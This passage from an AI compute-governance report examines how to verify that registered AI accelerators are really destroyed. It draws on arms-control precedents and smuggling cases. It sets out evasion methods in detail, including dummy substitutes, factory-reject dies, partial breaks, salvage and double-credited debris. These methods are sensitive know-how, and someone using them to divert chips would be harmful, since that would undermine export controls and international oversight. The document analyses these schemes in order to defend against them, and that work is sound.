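An owner who extracted the key would not need to move anything. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, warn that someone with a chip's private key could fake its location. The owner could also program a cheap device to identify itself as an H100, destroy that device and keep the real H100. Nvidia could revoke the certificate of any accelerator removed from the register. The real H100 would then fail any later check, but its owner would have no reason to submit it to one.

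A physical unclonable function (PUF) is a circuit that measures tiny random manufacturing differences between transistors meant to be identical, and turns them into a secret number specific to that chip. SciTechDaily quotes Srini Devadas, whose research at MIT led to a company selling the technology, as saying that the number "doesn't exist when the chip is powered down". A broken die therefore has no number to read. Harper, in *Researchers reveal chips that commit 'circuit suicide'*, also mentions reports that researchers used an electron microscope to clone PUFs based on a common type of on-chip memory, so the word "unclonable" is optimistic.

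Those reports prompted a team led from the University of Vermont to build a PUF that can destroy itself, which it demonstrated on a test chip. One method of destruction uses high voltage to push metal atoms out of place until a connection fails. The other applies 2.5 volts to transistors designed for less than 1 volt. Self-destruction would help with retirement only if the processor could not run without its PUF. Otherwise, an owner who wanted to divert the accelerator could destroy its PUF and keep a working device with no identity.

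MIT News' *Chip-processing method could assist cryptography schemes to keep data secure* (2026) describes a way to give two chips the same PUF. The researchers build linked transistors along the boundary between two neighbouring chips and apply high voltage until some of them break down. The pattern of failures is random, but both chips share it. They then cut the chips apart, and liken the two chips to the halves of a torn sheet of paper. In a prototype, the two patterns matched with more than 98 per cent reliability.

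Unlike a fracture surface, the twin chips would provide a matching half before the accelerator breaks. A verifier could keep one twin from the day of manufacture and test it against the other just before destruction, as long as both still worked. The researchers describe the work as preliminary and had small medical devices in mind, not accelerators.

It is also unclear which of these ideas manufacturers could adopt cheaply. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) calls it an open question how to add a physical identifier to every AI chip at reasonable cost without harming the chip. *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (2024) likewise lists hard-to-fake identifiers as an unsolved problem, and suggests PUFs or engraving a number during wafer production. An engraved number would at least survive on one fragment of a broken die.

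### Lessons from arms control

Arms-control researchers faced a similar problem in the 1980s, when they wanted to limit the numbers of weapons that looked alike and moved around. *Using Tags to Monitor Numerical Limits in Arms Control Agreements* (Fetter and Garwin, 1989) proposed attaching a tag to each permitted weapon. A single untagged weapon would prove a violation, so inspectors would not need to count every weapon.

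*Tags* (Fetter and Garwin, 1990) shows how much easier it is to detect extra weapons when their tags cannot be copied. In its example, an owner is allowed 20,000 tanks at 50 sites but adds 10 per cent more, painted with duplicate numbers. Inspectors who checked a tenth of the tanks at two random sites each week would need about a year to have a 50 per cent chance of finding a duplicate. If the permitted tanks had tags that nobody could copy, checking a tenth of the tanks at a single site would give a 98 per cent chance of finding an untagged one.

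They describe three ways to defeat a tag, all of which apply to accelerators. An owner can counterfeit the tag, for example by copying a serial number, or swap it by moving a labelled lid to another package. The owner can also spoof the reader by relaying signals from a genuine tag, so that a decoy board is mistaken for an accelerator in another building.

Fetter and Garwin would tag an essential part of the weapon to make swapping less useful. A permanent tag on a tank's fender does little, because the owner can unbolt the fender and fit it to one tank after another. A tag on the turret limits the number of turrets, and therefore the number of tanks. The essential part of an accelerator is its processor die, but the serial number is often on a less essential part that can be moved to another accelerator.

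The tag could also be part of the weapon itself, such as the roughness of a patch of metal. The monitoring side would have to record this fingerprint on site and read it again later with the same type of instrument. The surface must not change in between, so Fetter and Garwin suggest using the bottom of a drilled hole and screwing a cap over the hole. The back of a processor die has no such protection. It is heated for years under a cooling assembly, and technicians may scrape it clean during repairs.

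Fetter and Garwin expected surface roughness to be difficult to copy. Tolk (1992), in *Reflective Particle Technology for Identification of Critical Components*, is more pessimistic. Tolk worked at Sandia, an American nuclear weapons laboratory, and reports his colleague Don Bauder's principle that a determined adversary can duplicate any surface feature at any magnification practical for use in the field. Bauder thought random patterns in more than two dimensions were the hardest to copy.

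Bauder's principle applies to fracture surfaces because they are surface features, and Dawood and colleagues' silicone casts are consistent with this. However, a convincing forgery of a die fragment would also need the right circuits running up to the broken edge.

Sandia's own tag was a patch of clear adhesive full of mineral flakes, which produced a different pattern of bright spots when lit from each direction. Experienced operators could match photographs of these patterns reliably, but they could not detect the slight shifts that a careful counterfeit would contain, so Sandia compared the images by computer. An inspector who matches fragments by eye may likewise miss a forgery prepared by the owner. In a letter published by the American Physical Society (APS), Fuller writes that the US government once accepted only two passive tags for strategic weapons. One used mineral flakes, and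 the other used ultrasound to record natural patterns beneath the surface.

Similar fingerprints might work for accelerators. bunnie shows how to photograph the inside of a mounted chip with infrared light, which passes through silicon. A modified camera costing about $180 can photograph the wiring closest to the transistors through the exposed back of a die. The images resolve details of about a micrometre, enough to help identify a die's model but not the individual die. Some also show faint diagonal marks that wafer processing left on the surface. These marks could serve as a fingerprint if they differ from die to die, but bunnie does not test this.

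A fingerprint on the die itself would make fracture matching less important. An inspector could directly connect any fragment that kept enough of its original surface to the register, and would need fracture matches only for the other fragments.

Fetter and Garwin also expected tags to reduce the need to monitor how owners destroyed their weapons. The owner would hand back the tag, and any weapon that secretly survived would be untagged and therefore illegal. This works less well for chips because a hidden accelerator needs little more than electricity and cooling, whereas a hidden missile force needs testing, repairs and trained crews, any of which might expose it.

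### Keeping one piece

Because the electrical identifiers are lost when the chip is broken, a verifier could read them just before the break and keep a piece of the die afterwards. The protocol in the table is original to this report and appears not to have been published elsewhere.

| Step | What it shows | What it depends on |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Read the ECID and check the device key | The registered chip is answering | Honest production records and keys, and a direct connection |
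| 2. Run a test calculation | The chip works, so destroying it removes computing power | A test that a decoy cannot pass |
| 3. Break the processor die under observation | The chip can no longer calculate | An unbroken view since step 1 |
| 4. Give the verifier one piece of the die | An object tied to the register entry still exists | Secure storage and labelling |
| 5. Match the remaining debris to that piece at a later date | The rest of the same die has come back | A matching method that works on silicon |
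| 6. Shred the debris | Nobody can salvage what the owner brought back | Observation of the shredder |

The first two steps guard against substitution only if the accelerator operates without outside help. The inspector should supply the power and the test equipment, and enclose the board so that it cannot relay questions to a chip elsewhere. The calculation should be hard enough that a cheaper accelerator would take noticeably longer.

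Many retired accelerators will no longer work, so they cannot pass either step. If the fault is in the circuit board, an engineer could move the package to a working board and test it there. If the die is dead, the inspector has to rely on printed numbers or an earlier image of its surface. Scher and colleagues suggest that governments could buy broken AI chips at a reduced price, to certify their destruction and make sure nobody repairs them. Governments would then have the chips, but not proof of which register entries they belonged to.

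Once an inspector has watched a crack run through the middle of the processor die, that die is permanently unusable, whatever happens to the debris. The fracture match in step 5 therefore adds evidence only about parts that may have survived the first break, such as the memory stacks, and only if they are still attached to the matching piece of the die. The broken edges will still fit even if the owner has removed those parts in the meantime. An accelerator with two processor dies needs a kept piece from each.

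Breaking a die needs only a small press, so the delay would let inspectors do it at the data centre and leave the debris there until they had enough to justify a visit to a shredding plant. Error rates would also be easier to manage than with an unsorted pile, because each kept piece would have a label and the inspector would compare it with only one bag of debris.

If the verifier keeps one piece of a broken die, the owner still has the opposite face of the same break and can study it for as long as the debris is in storage. An owner who wanted to keep the memory stacks could use that time to look for another broken die with a similar edge, or to make a copy. The verifier's piece therefore lacks one of the protections Fetter and Garwin describe for tags, which is to build in features that the other side doesn't know about.

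The kept piece can be small. A 3 mm square from the corner of a die would have two broken edges, each longer than the 1.65 mm that the steel method needs and the 2.1 mm or more that silicon might need. It would be about 1 per cent of an 800 mm² die and weigh about 16 milligrams, so the pieces from 10,000 dies would weigh about 160 grams. The press must also break the die through the middle, because a die that has lost only a corner might still have usable circuits. The owner would have to protect the matching edge until step 5, which rules out fine shredding before then.

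Confidentiality may be harder to settle than size. A rival government could take apart even a small piece to study its circuits or look for stored keys. This matters less for an H100, which a rival could buy whole, than for a chip that a company designs for its own use. The parties could store the pieces in the owner's country under both sides' seals, or give them to a neutral body that reports only whether each one matches. The verifier could instead take a height map and leave the silicon with the owner, but then nobody could remeasure the original edge if the two sides disputed a match.

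## How a working chip can survive a correct match

An owner could keep 100 of the 10,000 H100s by filling 100 of the bags with the matching halves of dead dies. Even an inspector who never made a mistake would accept them all, because the halves would belong together, and the register would list 100 working accelerators as destroyed. Using halves of different dies instead would gain the owner almost nothing, because a reliable inspector would probably reject them all.

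Better matching doesn't help with this kind of cheating, which happens at different times and defeats different conditions for removing an entry from the register.

| When | What the owner does | Condition it defeats |
|---|---|---|
| Before the break | Presents a dead die, a dummy or a cheaper chip as the registered accelerator | Identity |
| During the break | Breaks the board or lid but spares the processor die or the HBM | Completeness |
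| After the break | Repairs the accelerator or salvages its parts | Irreversibility |
| After the break | Presents debris from one die for two entries | Count |

There appears to be no public case of anyone faking the destruction of an AI accelerator. The nearest evidence comes from smuggling prosecutions, the repair trade in China and a lawsuit over phones that a recycler should have destroyed.

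### Dummies and moved labels

In the most detailed smuggling case, US prosecutors charged a co-founder of the server maker Supermicro and two others in March 2026. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Three Charged With Conspiring To Unlawfully Divert U.S. Artificial Intelligence Technology* alleges that a company in Southeast Asia bought about $2.5 billion worth of servers in 2024 and 2025, falsely claiming to be their final user. The three defendants allegedly had large numbers of them repackaged in unmarked boxes and sent to China. To hide this from Supermicro's compliance staff, they allegedly set out thousands of non-working replicas where the real servers should have been.

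At an audit in August 2025, the staff recorded 2,107 servers, according to EconoTimes' *Five U.S. Cases Trace Alleged Routes for Nvidia Equipment to China*. Servers of this kind typically hold eight accelerators each, so 2,107 real ones would have held nearly 17,000. The Commerce Department did its own inspection in December. Before it, two brokers, one of them Ting-Wei Sun, allegedly used a hair dryer to move labels and serial-number stickers onto dummy servers and their boxes. Sun also allegedly made false statements to the inspecting officer, according to The Indian Express' *Super Micro contractor pleads guilty in scheme to divert AI servers*.

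Sun pleaded guilty in October 2026 to four counts, including conspiracies to violate export controls and obstruct justice. A court will sentence him in September 2027 (Constantin, 2026, *Super Micro case ‘fixer’ pleads guilty to sending AI servers to China*). The co-founder, Yih-Shyan Liaw, has pleaded not guilty, and the third defendant, Ruei-Tsang Chang, has not appeared in court. Prosecutors have not charged Supermicro. Sun's plea does not settle the case against Liaw and Chang, so the account of what they did remains an allegation.

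The inspectors in this case wanted to know whether the servers were in the warehouse. The same dummies could also have been used to fake the servers' destruction. Someone could have snapped a replica's circuit board in two, and the inspectors would have found a perfect match between the halves of an object with a registered serial number.

A smuggler may also remove the identifying marks from a real accelerator. The U.S. Department of Justice's *U.S. authorities shut down major China-linked AI tech smuggling network* describes a Texas investigation called Operation Gatekeeper. Workers in US warehouses allegedly replaced the Nvidia labels on processors with the name of a fake company, Sandkyan. The man accused of employing them had been charged but not convicted when the department published its account. Another man in the investigation, Alan Hao Hsu, had pleaded guilty to smuggling. He and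 others exported or tried to export at least $160 million worth of H100 and H200 processors.

An inspector who examines the silicon should catch most dummies and many cheaper chips, because a dummy has no processor die and a cheaper model usually has a different circuit layout. But designers often use the same die layout in several products. Nvidia's H800, which it made to comply with earlier US export rules, was essentially an H100 with slower links to other processors, so the two would be hard to tell apart once broken.

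### Factory rejects

A die that failed its factory tests is a more convincing substitute. It comes from the same wafers as working dies and has the same circuits, thickness and crystal orientation, so an examiner comparing class characteristics would find no difference.

A reject die's fault may be one broken wire among billions of transistors. Manufacturers find such faults with electrical tests, which nobody can run on a die in pieces. A laboratory could search the fragments with an electron microscope, but the fault might be on a missing piece, and the break would have damaged the circuits near it. Even finding a fault would not show that the die was a reject, because Nvidia sells H100s with some processing blocks switched off, which lets it use dies with a few faults.

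Rejects are also plentiful. A simple model of chip manufacturing assumes that defects fall at random on the wafer. If A is the area of a die and D is the number of defects per unit area, the fraction of dies with no defect is:

Y = e<sup>−AD</sup>

An H100's die has an area of about 8 cm². Suppose there is one defect for every 10 cm² of wafer, so that D = 0.1. Then Y = e<sup>−0.8</sup>, or 45 per cent. On a wafer with 80 dies, 36 would have no defects and 44 would have at least one. If switching off faulty blocks rescued three-quarters of the 44, each wafer would leave 11 rejects, and ten wafers would supply 110, enough to replace 100 accelerators. The defect density and the rescue rate are assumptions, since manufacturers rarely publish either.

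The substitute has to be a die that nobody is counting, such as a factory reject, one made before the register began, or one already written off. Suppose an owner instead breaks a dead accelerator, A, that is still on the register, and reports it under the serial number of a working one, B. The owner gains little, because A's entry remains and an inspector will eventually ask to see A.

A test calculation just before the break would expose a reject, but the inspector would have to excuse accelerators that had really failed. If 5 per cent of the batch of 10,000 could not start, the inspector would have to excuse 500, five times as many as the owner needs to hide 100 working accelerators.

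Governments could also require factories to account for every reject and destroy it under supervision. This would not cover scrap that left the factory before the rule began, and it would rely on honest record-keeping. Forgery by insiders is a realistic concern. In August 2026 Taiwan indicted nine people, reportedly including a senior Nvidia manager and two Supermicro employees, over forged documents for server exports (Slashdot, *Nvidia Senior Manager Linked To Supermicro Scheme Smuggling AI Servers To China*, 2026). EconoTimes reports that 74 of the 130 servers allegedly reached China. The charges concern export papers, not production records.

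An owner might also influence the inspector. The US indictment alleges that Chang arranged for a "friendly" auditor and helped produce false leases, so that the buyer would appear to have enough data-centre space (*How prosecutors allege Supermicro-linked employees and associates diverted AI servers to China*, 2026).

Official advice would not have stopped this. The US Bureau of Industry and Security, which enforces export controls, published its *Industry Guidance to Prevent Diversion of Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* in May 2025, three months before the audit that allegedly counted dummies. The guidance recommends that suppliers visit data centres or use independent certified auditors, but an auditor can follow this advice and still count labelled boxes without finding out what is inside them. It also does not cover destruction.

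### Breaking the wrong part

A break can miss the valuable silicon by accident. Suppose a package is 60 mm wide and has a processor die 26 mm wide at its centre. A straight crack parallel to one side, at a random position, would have a 34/60 (57 per cent) chance of missing the die. The two halves might still match along the lid and the base board. Careless breaking produces the same result as cheating, so an owner caught with an intact die could claim that the press missed it by accident.

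A crack through the processor die may leave the memory intact. In an H100, the memory stacks stand in rows along two opposite sides of the die, so a crack down the middle, parallel to those rows, ruins the processor but misses every stack. An inspector who matched the two halves would be wrong to record that all the valuable parts were destroyed, even though the accelerator no longer works.

In a Blackwell module, a crack can break one of the two processor dies and leave the other whole. The surviving die would need a new package, and perhaps another die to pair with it, before anyone could use it. It is unclear whether a diverter could do that work, and a verifier who counts the whole module as destroyed would be relying on its difficulty.

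To guard against partial destruction, the inspector can compare the debris with a parts list for the model and look for a break in every die listed. An X-ray image of the fragments could reveal memory stacks that are still whole. In principle, three parallel cracks would be enough to break every die in an H100, with one through each row of memory stacks and one through the processor die.

Each extra crack adds a comparison if the inspector wants to match every break. With one match per package and a false non-match rate of 1 per cent, 100 honest packages in the batch of 10,000 would fail. With three matches per package, the expected number rises to:

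10,000 × (1 − 0.99<sup>3</sup>) ≈ 297

The thin memory dies might fail more often than that, but the inspector can see that a stack has broken without matching the memory fragments.

### Devices that came back from the recycler

An accelerator may survive even when its owner wants it destroyed. Apple complained that this happened to old devices it hired GEEP Canada, a recycler, to dismantle. Between January 2015 and December 2017, Apple sent GEEP nearly 532,000 iPhones, more than 25,000 iPads and more than 19,000 watches. Apple recorded the serial numbers and required certificates of destruction, according to Resource Recycling (2020).

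Apple alleges that GEEP sold non-working devices to other companies, which "fixed" and resold them. ITPro's *Apple recycling partner accused of reselling over 100,000 devices* reports that the legal complaint gives the number as 103,845, about 18 per cent of the devices sent to GEEP. GEEP did not deny the thefts but blamed three "rogue" employees in a countersuit, according to MacDailyNews (2020). These are claims in a civil dispute, not findings by a court.

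Apple says it discovered the resales because the devices were active on cellular networks. It could compare their identities with its list of devices sent for destruction. A chip register would allow the same check if a supposedly destroyed accelerator reappeared, but only if the device made contact. MyJoyOnline notes that the 18 per cent leaves out devices with no cellular radio, so the true share could be higher. An accelerator has no such radio and can work in a private building without contacting Nvidia.

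Cameras have a mixed record in these cases. Apple alleges that GEEP's workers hid devices from the cameras (Paben, 2020, *The details on Apple’s lawsuit against recycling processor*). In the Supermicro case, surveillance cameras recorded the alleged relabelling of the dummies, and prosecutors published the images. Continuous observation is the obvious remedy for both kinds of cheating, provided it covers the places where somebody could make a switch.

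Weighing the debris would be cheaper but works poorly for chips. Apple's complaint, as quoted by MyJoyOnline, states that at least 11,766 pounds of devices left GEEP's premises undestroyed and that GEEP confirmed this. A careful audit could notice that loss, which is about 5.3 tonnes. An 800 mm² processor die weighs about 1.4 grams, so 100 missing dies would weigh about 140 grams. Even if each accelerator weighed only half a kilogram, a batch of 10,000 would weigh 5 tonnes, and the missing dies would make up about 0.003 per cent of it. Dust and loose screws could account for a difference that small.

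### Repair and salvage

Someone who obtained a damaged accelerator could find people to repair it. In July 2025, around a dozen small companies in China were repairing advanced Nvidia processors, according to a Reuters report carried by BNN Bloomberg, *In China, repair demand for banned Nvidia AI chipsets booms* (2025). Most of the processors were H100s, which the United States had banned from sale there. One company, in Shenzhen, repaired up to 500 a month and had a room that could hold 256 servers for testing. Another said it could repair up to 200 a month. If those figures are accurate, the two companies could process 100 diverted accelerators in less than a week.

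The volumes are uncertain because the companies spoke anonymously and gave their own figures. Nvidia disputes that the business makes sense, saying that using restricted products without its approved support is "a nonstarter, both technically and economically". The report also concerns accelerators that had worn out, often after years of continuous use, not ones deliberately broken to retire them.

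Even so, it helps show which kinds of damage can be repaired. The companies replace broken parts, fix fans and repair faults in circuit boards and memory. None of these services would fix a processor die with a crack through its circuits, but a repairer might be able to move an undamaged package from a snapped circuit board to a new board.

The memory might also be salvaged, but someone would have to remove a stack from the package without damaging any of its thin dies, test it, and attach it to another processor. The researchers who melted the solder to take HBM out of a package wanted to measure it, not reuse it. The Chinese repairers' work on memory faults suggests there could be demand for spare parts, but the Reuters report does not specify whether they replace whole stacks. HBM from retired accelerators could plausibly be reused, but a verifier has little evidence about how often this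 would succeed.

Breaking the package also makes salvage harder, because bending it can crack the memory dies or loosen their connections, even where the stacks look intact. A verifier could rule out salvage by breaking each stack separately or by shredding the debris right after the match.

### One die, two credits

An owner can also use the debris from one destroyed accelerator to claim credit for more than one. Suppose a die breaks into a row of four pieces, A, B, C and D. The owner puts A and B in one bag and C and D in another. The pieces in each bag match, so an inspector who requires one match per entry would credit two accelerators. A die that breaks into a row of n pieces could yield up to n/2 credits, rounded down, so ten pieces could yield five.

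The inspector could expose this by matching B with C, but would have to compare pieces from different bags. A batch of 10,000 bags has about 50 million pairs, so even with one comparison per pair, a false-match rate of 1 in 10,000 would raise about 5,000 false alarms. Counting one landmark corner per die avoids this problem, because only one of the two bags could contain that corner.

The landmark method works only within one batch. An owner who keeps the debris can present the same corners at the next inspection, or to an inspector from a different authority. In the closest precedent, the Supermicro case, the defendants allegedly used some of the same dummies to deceive first the company's auditors and then the Commerce Department, as Fortune (2026) reports. Neither inspection by itself would reveal the reuse.

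To prevent the same corner from being credited twice, a verifier can keep it or watch it being shredded, and share records with other authorities. But the records would need to identify the individual fragment, for example with a height map of its broken edge. The owner could defeat even that by breaking off a little more of the edge between visits.

### What a diverted accelerator is worth

Public reports give rough prices for accelerators and for some of the services that a cheat might buy.

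| Item | Reported price | Per accelerator |
|---|---|---|
| Order for about 2,400 H100s from a buyer in China | $120 million | $50,000 |
| Server with eight B200s in China, 2025 | More than 3 million yuan | About $52,000 or more |
| Repair by one Shenzhen company | 10,000–20,000 yuan | $1,400–$2,800 |
| Setting up a shell company | A few thousand dollars | Tens of dollars, for 100 accelerators |

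The prices for the H100 order and the shell company come from *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* (Grunewald and Fist, 2025), and the others come from BNN Bloomberg. At $50,000 each, 100 diverted H100s would be worth $5 million. Retired ones would fetch less, but even if age had reduced their value by three-quarters, they would be worth $1.25 million. Repairing all 100 at the higher repair price would cost $280,000, leaving $970,000 to cover the shell company, the substitutes and the risk.

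Substitutes can cost much less than the goods they replace. If each of the 2,107 servers in the August audit had been a replica costing $10,000, a deliberately high guess, the total would have been $21 million, less than 1 per cent of the $2.5 billion that the buyer spent on servers. A substitute for a destruction inspection would need real silicon in a realistic package, so it would probably cost more per accelerator than an empty replica. But the silicon could come from rejected chips, which have little value to a manufacturer except as scrap.

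To deter such schemes, a verifier has to catch enough of them. Suppose a scheme brings in G if it succeeds. If it fails, the cheat loses the accelerators and pays a fine of 2G. The Justice Department gives twice the gross gain as the maximum fine for Hsu's company. If the probability of being caught is d, the cheat's expected gain is:

(1 − d)G − 2dG = (1 − 3d)G

This is positive whenever d is less than one third. With a repair bill of 22 per cent of G, as in the example above, the threshold falls to about 26 per cent. If a court imposed less than the maximum fine, the verifier would need to catch a larger share. Prison matters more to the people involved. Each Supermicro defendant faced a charge with a maximum sentence of 20 years. Neither fines nor prison would deter a government that diverted accelerators for its own use.

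Chip smugglers probably face a low chance of detection at present. The Bureau of Industry and Security had $55 million to spend on enforcing export controls in 2024, and one officer covered all of Southeast Asia and Australasia. Grunewald and Fist estimate that the profits from three reported smuggling cases exceeded that budget. They also estimate that between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips were smuggled into China in 2024, with a median of 140,000. They based this estimate on press reports and online listings, some of which may have been fake.

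These figures suggest that faking a destruction would have been an inefficient way to obtain accelerators in 2024. Buyers in China could order new ones through a foreign shell company, and Grunewald and Fist found that smuggled chips did not cost much more than legal ones. In the 2,400-processor order, a broker rented space in a Malaysian data centre to house the H100s temporarily, in case Nvidia's staff came to inspect them. The buyer did not need to account for the accelerators once they had left.

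A register would change this. If each owner had to account for every accelerator from the factory onwards, the Malaysian buyer would soon have to explain 2,400 missing accelerators, and a natural way to do so would be to report them as destroyed. The price of unregistered accelerators would probably also rise as other sources disappeared. A verifier should therefore not take the current absence of fake destructions as a sign that they would stay rare under a register.

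## Witnessing destruction and inspecting a sample

Many of these schemes work because the inspector sees only debris. An inspector who tests a working accelerator, keeps it in sight and watches a machine destroy it can prevent most of them. Arms-control inspectors have worked this way since the late 1980s. But when Iraq destroyed many of its weapons in secret in 1991, United Nations inspectors had to work out from the remains what had been destroyed.

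### Elimination under the missile treaties

The INF Treaty of 1987 required the United States and the Soviet Union to give up all their ground-launched missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 km. By 1991 they had destroyed 2,692 missiles, according to the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation. Under an annex, the *Protocol on Procedures Governing the Elimination of the Missile Systems* (1987), each country notified the other before it destroyed anything. Immediately before destruction began, an inspector from the other country recorded the type and number of missiles and could look inside their launch canisters. If the owner burned a missile stage, the inspector had to watch it continuously from that check until the fire was out. Both countries then confirmed in writing what had been destroyed.

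The treaty banned every missile of these types, so inspectors did not need to know which individual missile they were watching. START I, signed in 1991, limited long-range nuclear weapons without banning them, and its rules are closer to what a chip register needs. Under the *Protocol on Procedures Governing the Conversion or Elimination of the Items*, inspectors read a unique identifier on each mobile missile before its destruction. The missile counted against the owner's limit until the whole procedure was complete.

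Both treaties specified where to cut. Under the INF Treaty, for example, the owner had to cut a launcher's chassis into two roughly equal pieces at a place that was "not an assembly joint", because pieces separated at a joint could be bolted back together. An equivalent rule for accelerators would require a break through each die and would not count separating a package at its solder as destruction.

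The INF Treaty also let the owner remove the nuclear warhead and guidance system before the missile reached the inspectors. Because the treaty counted missiles and not warheads, this left no loophole, but it shows that negotiators have to agree in advance which parts the owner may remove. An accelerator's owner could safely keep the cooling block. If the owner could keep the memory stacks, the register would need to count them separately.

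Under START, inspectors did not have to witness all destruction in person. Destroyed missile silos had to stay visible to satellites for 90 days. The owner of a retired bomber cut off its tail and wings, severed the fuselage, and left the remains in the open for up to 90 days. Inspecting debris afterwards worked for bombers because they are few, large and expensive to fake. Satellites cannot see a processor being destroyed, and a person could swap one for another in seconds.

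The INF Treaty had a separate rule for missiles lost or destroyed by accident. The owner had 48 hours to report the missile's type, its approximate location and the circumstances, and the other country could inspect the spot. A chip agreement would need a similar rule for fires in data centres.

Inspectors who watch hardware being destroyed can still disagree about whether it was enough. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (Baker, 2023) notes that in 2001 Russia disputed whether the United States had destroyed enough of the stages of one type of missile.

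### Supervising the destruction of chemical weapons

Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, inspectors from the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) stay at a destruction plant while it operates and monitor it by eye and with instruments. The United States destroyed the last declared stockpile in July 2023. Much of the inspectors' work is measuring quantities, since tonnes of mustard agent are interchangeable. A chip register, however, has to link each destroyed object to its own entry.

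The UN supervised the destruction of Iraq's chemical weapons, the first such operation under any international organisation. UNMOVIC's *Summary of the compendium of Iraq's proscribed weapons programmes* (2006) reports that Iraq destroyed 22,000 filled munitions, more than 16,000 empty ones and 690 tons of chemical agent under supervision between 1991 and 1994. (UNMOVIC was the UN inspection body for Iraq from 1999.) The inspectors also assessed Iraq's proposed methods. More than 100 experts from 25 countries served in the group overseeing the work from 1992 to 1994. AI accelerators are much safer to handle, so supervising the destruction of a similar number should take fewer people.

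### Counting what Iraq had already destroyed

After the 1991 Gulf War, the UN Security Council ordered Iraq to destroy its chemical and biological weapons and its longer-range missiles under international supervision. Iraq declared 48 missiles and destroyed them in front of inspectors from UNSCOM, UNMOVIC's predecessor. In March 1992 it admitted that it had held back another 85 and claimed to have destroyed them in secret the previous summer.

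According to an UNSCOM briefing published by the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies (2008), Iraq blew up missiles and warheads, buried the remains in the desert and melted down other items. It later told the Security Council that the destruction was "carried out entirely unrecorded", because it had not expected to have to prove anything.

Inspectors could still verify much of the missile count using serial numbers. They dug up the remains, examined them and compared the serial numbers with a list from the Soviet Union, which had supplied the missiles. By 1997 they could account for 817 of the 819 operational Scud missiles that Iraq had imported, according to UNMOVIC. Iraq had fired most of these in wars and tests, so excavation mattered mainly for the ones it claimed to have destroyed in secret.

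The Iraq Survey Group, a US-led team that searched Iraq after the 2003 invasion, explains why a few missiles remained in doubt. Inspectors saw one missile's warhead in the debris in 1992 but could not find it when they checked again in 1996. They also found a nozzle with a partly illegible number. The best guesses at the number did not match any missile that Iraq had received, and the nozzle had also disappeared by 1996.

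Fracture matching might have helped identify the nozzle. If its broken edge had fitted an engine part with a legible number, inspectors could have used that number to identify the nozzle too. This would have worked only if the nozzle had broken off rather than separated at a joint. The inspectors appear to have relied on serial numbers and distinctive parts rather than on matching broken edges.

The inspectors had less success with missiles that Iraq had built itself, for which no foreign supplier had a list. UNSCOM's *Letter dated 27 January 1999 from the Permanent Representatives* (1999) reports that inspectors found no remains of seven such missiles or of about 50 conventional warheads, half of them imported. According to the Federation of American Scientists, Iraq said that it had made about 80 major engine subsystems, rejected 53 as unfit, used 17 in tests and destroyed the other 10.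 These numbers add up, but Iraq supplied all of them. A verifier would have the same difficulty with a chip maker that reported its own factory rejects.

The R-400, a bomb that Iraq filled with chemical or biological agents, was even harder to count. Iraq had made 1,550 and said it had secretly destroyed more than 1,000. About 500 of these were in such small or damaged pieces that inspectors could not count them. UNSCOM therefore asked for records of the bombs' parachute tail sections. Each bomb needed one, so there could be no more bombs than tail sections. Counting one landmark corner per die relies on the same reasoning. Iraq supplied the information, but in 1999 inspectors still had to verify it on the ground.

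Iraq had claimed to have destroyed 157 R-400 bombs built for biological agents. UNMOVIC's *A summary of Iraq's chemical and biological munitions* (2004) reports that after excavation resumed in February 2003, diggers recovered eight intact bombs and components from 96 more. With 24 from an earlier dig, the total came to 128, according to the Arms Control Association's *Inspectors' Accomplishments in Iraq, 2002-2003*. After 12 years, 29 were still unaccounted for. Liquid from two of the intact bombs contained anthrax DNA and the chemicals Iraq had used to neutralise the agent. This supported Iraq's account of what it had done to the contents, even though the casings had survived.

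While one UN team moved these bombs and fragments to a safer place in early March 2003, others supervised the destruction of a newer missile, the Al Samoud 2. They could report a total of 46 missiles, 16 warheads, one launcher and five engines without having to reconstruct it from buried scrap (UN News (2003)).

### Tampering and missing remains

The briefing published by the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies alleges that Iraq also added, moved and removed pieces at some of the destruction sites. Iraq produced a document to show that it had destroyed 15 special warheads at Nibai on 9 July 1991, but an aerial photograph from that day showed no warheads or destruction there. Iraq also said that it had destroyed some missile launchers in July, and changed the date to October only after aerial photographs contradicted it.

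A fracture match could not have exposed these false dates, because it shows that two pieces were once joined but not when they broke apart. Inspectors could still find other evidence against Iraq's account in the remains. UNSCOM reports that laboratories found breakdown products of nerve agents on pieces of warheads that Iraq said it had never filled with chemical agents.

Missing remains did not prove that Iraq was hiding weapons. Neither the UN inspectors nor those who searched after the invasion found stockpiles of chemical munitions. UNMOVIC concluded in 2006 that Iraq had apparently declared the vast majority of what it had in 1991, and had destroyed it under supervision. Iraq's secret destruction of weapons still prolonged the inspections and left doubts about how many of each type had existed. These doubts mattered politically. According to the Arms Control Association, the Bush administration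 argued that force was needed to do what the inspectors could not.

The Project on Defense Alternatives judges that confidence was highest for the items that inspectors themselves had destroyed, removed or made harmless. The comparison with chips suggests that a verifier should insist on witnessing destruction wherever possible and should not treat every missing fragment as evidence of cheating.

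### Baker's elimination inspections

Baker's 2023 proposal adapts these methods to AI chips, as an illustration of what could work rather than a policy recommendation. States would report the location and unique identifier of every cutting-edge AI chip. They could keep these chips only in factories, data centres, storage sites and elimination facilities, or in transit between them for a limited time.

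An owner might divert chips from an elimination facility, for example by claiming to have melted them. To detect this, inspectors would watch the destruction and unattended equipment would monitor the site. Alternatively, Baker suggests making owners store old chips and eliminate them only once they are obsolete or unusable.

Baker also proposes filming chips in transit, fitting vehicles with GPS, and requiring sites to hold chips for a minimum period before shipping them on. Without a minimum period, staff at a storage site could always tell inspectors that the chips they wanted to see had just left.

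Testing each accelerator at the place of destruction would make the chain of custody much easier to maintain. If someone had swapped a working H100 for a dummy in transit, the dummy would fail the test and the H100 would stay on the register. The inspector would then need to watch each accelerator continuously only from its test until it was broken, which could be a few minutes.

This test does not work on accelerators that have already failed. Requiring owners to report failures within 48 hours, a deadline borrowed from the INF Treaty, would be a partial safeguard. Owners could still lie, but they could not wait until just before an inspection to decide which 100 accelerators to falsely report as failed.

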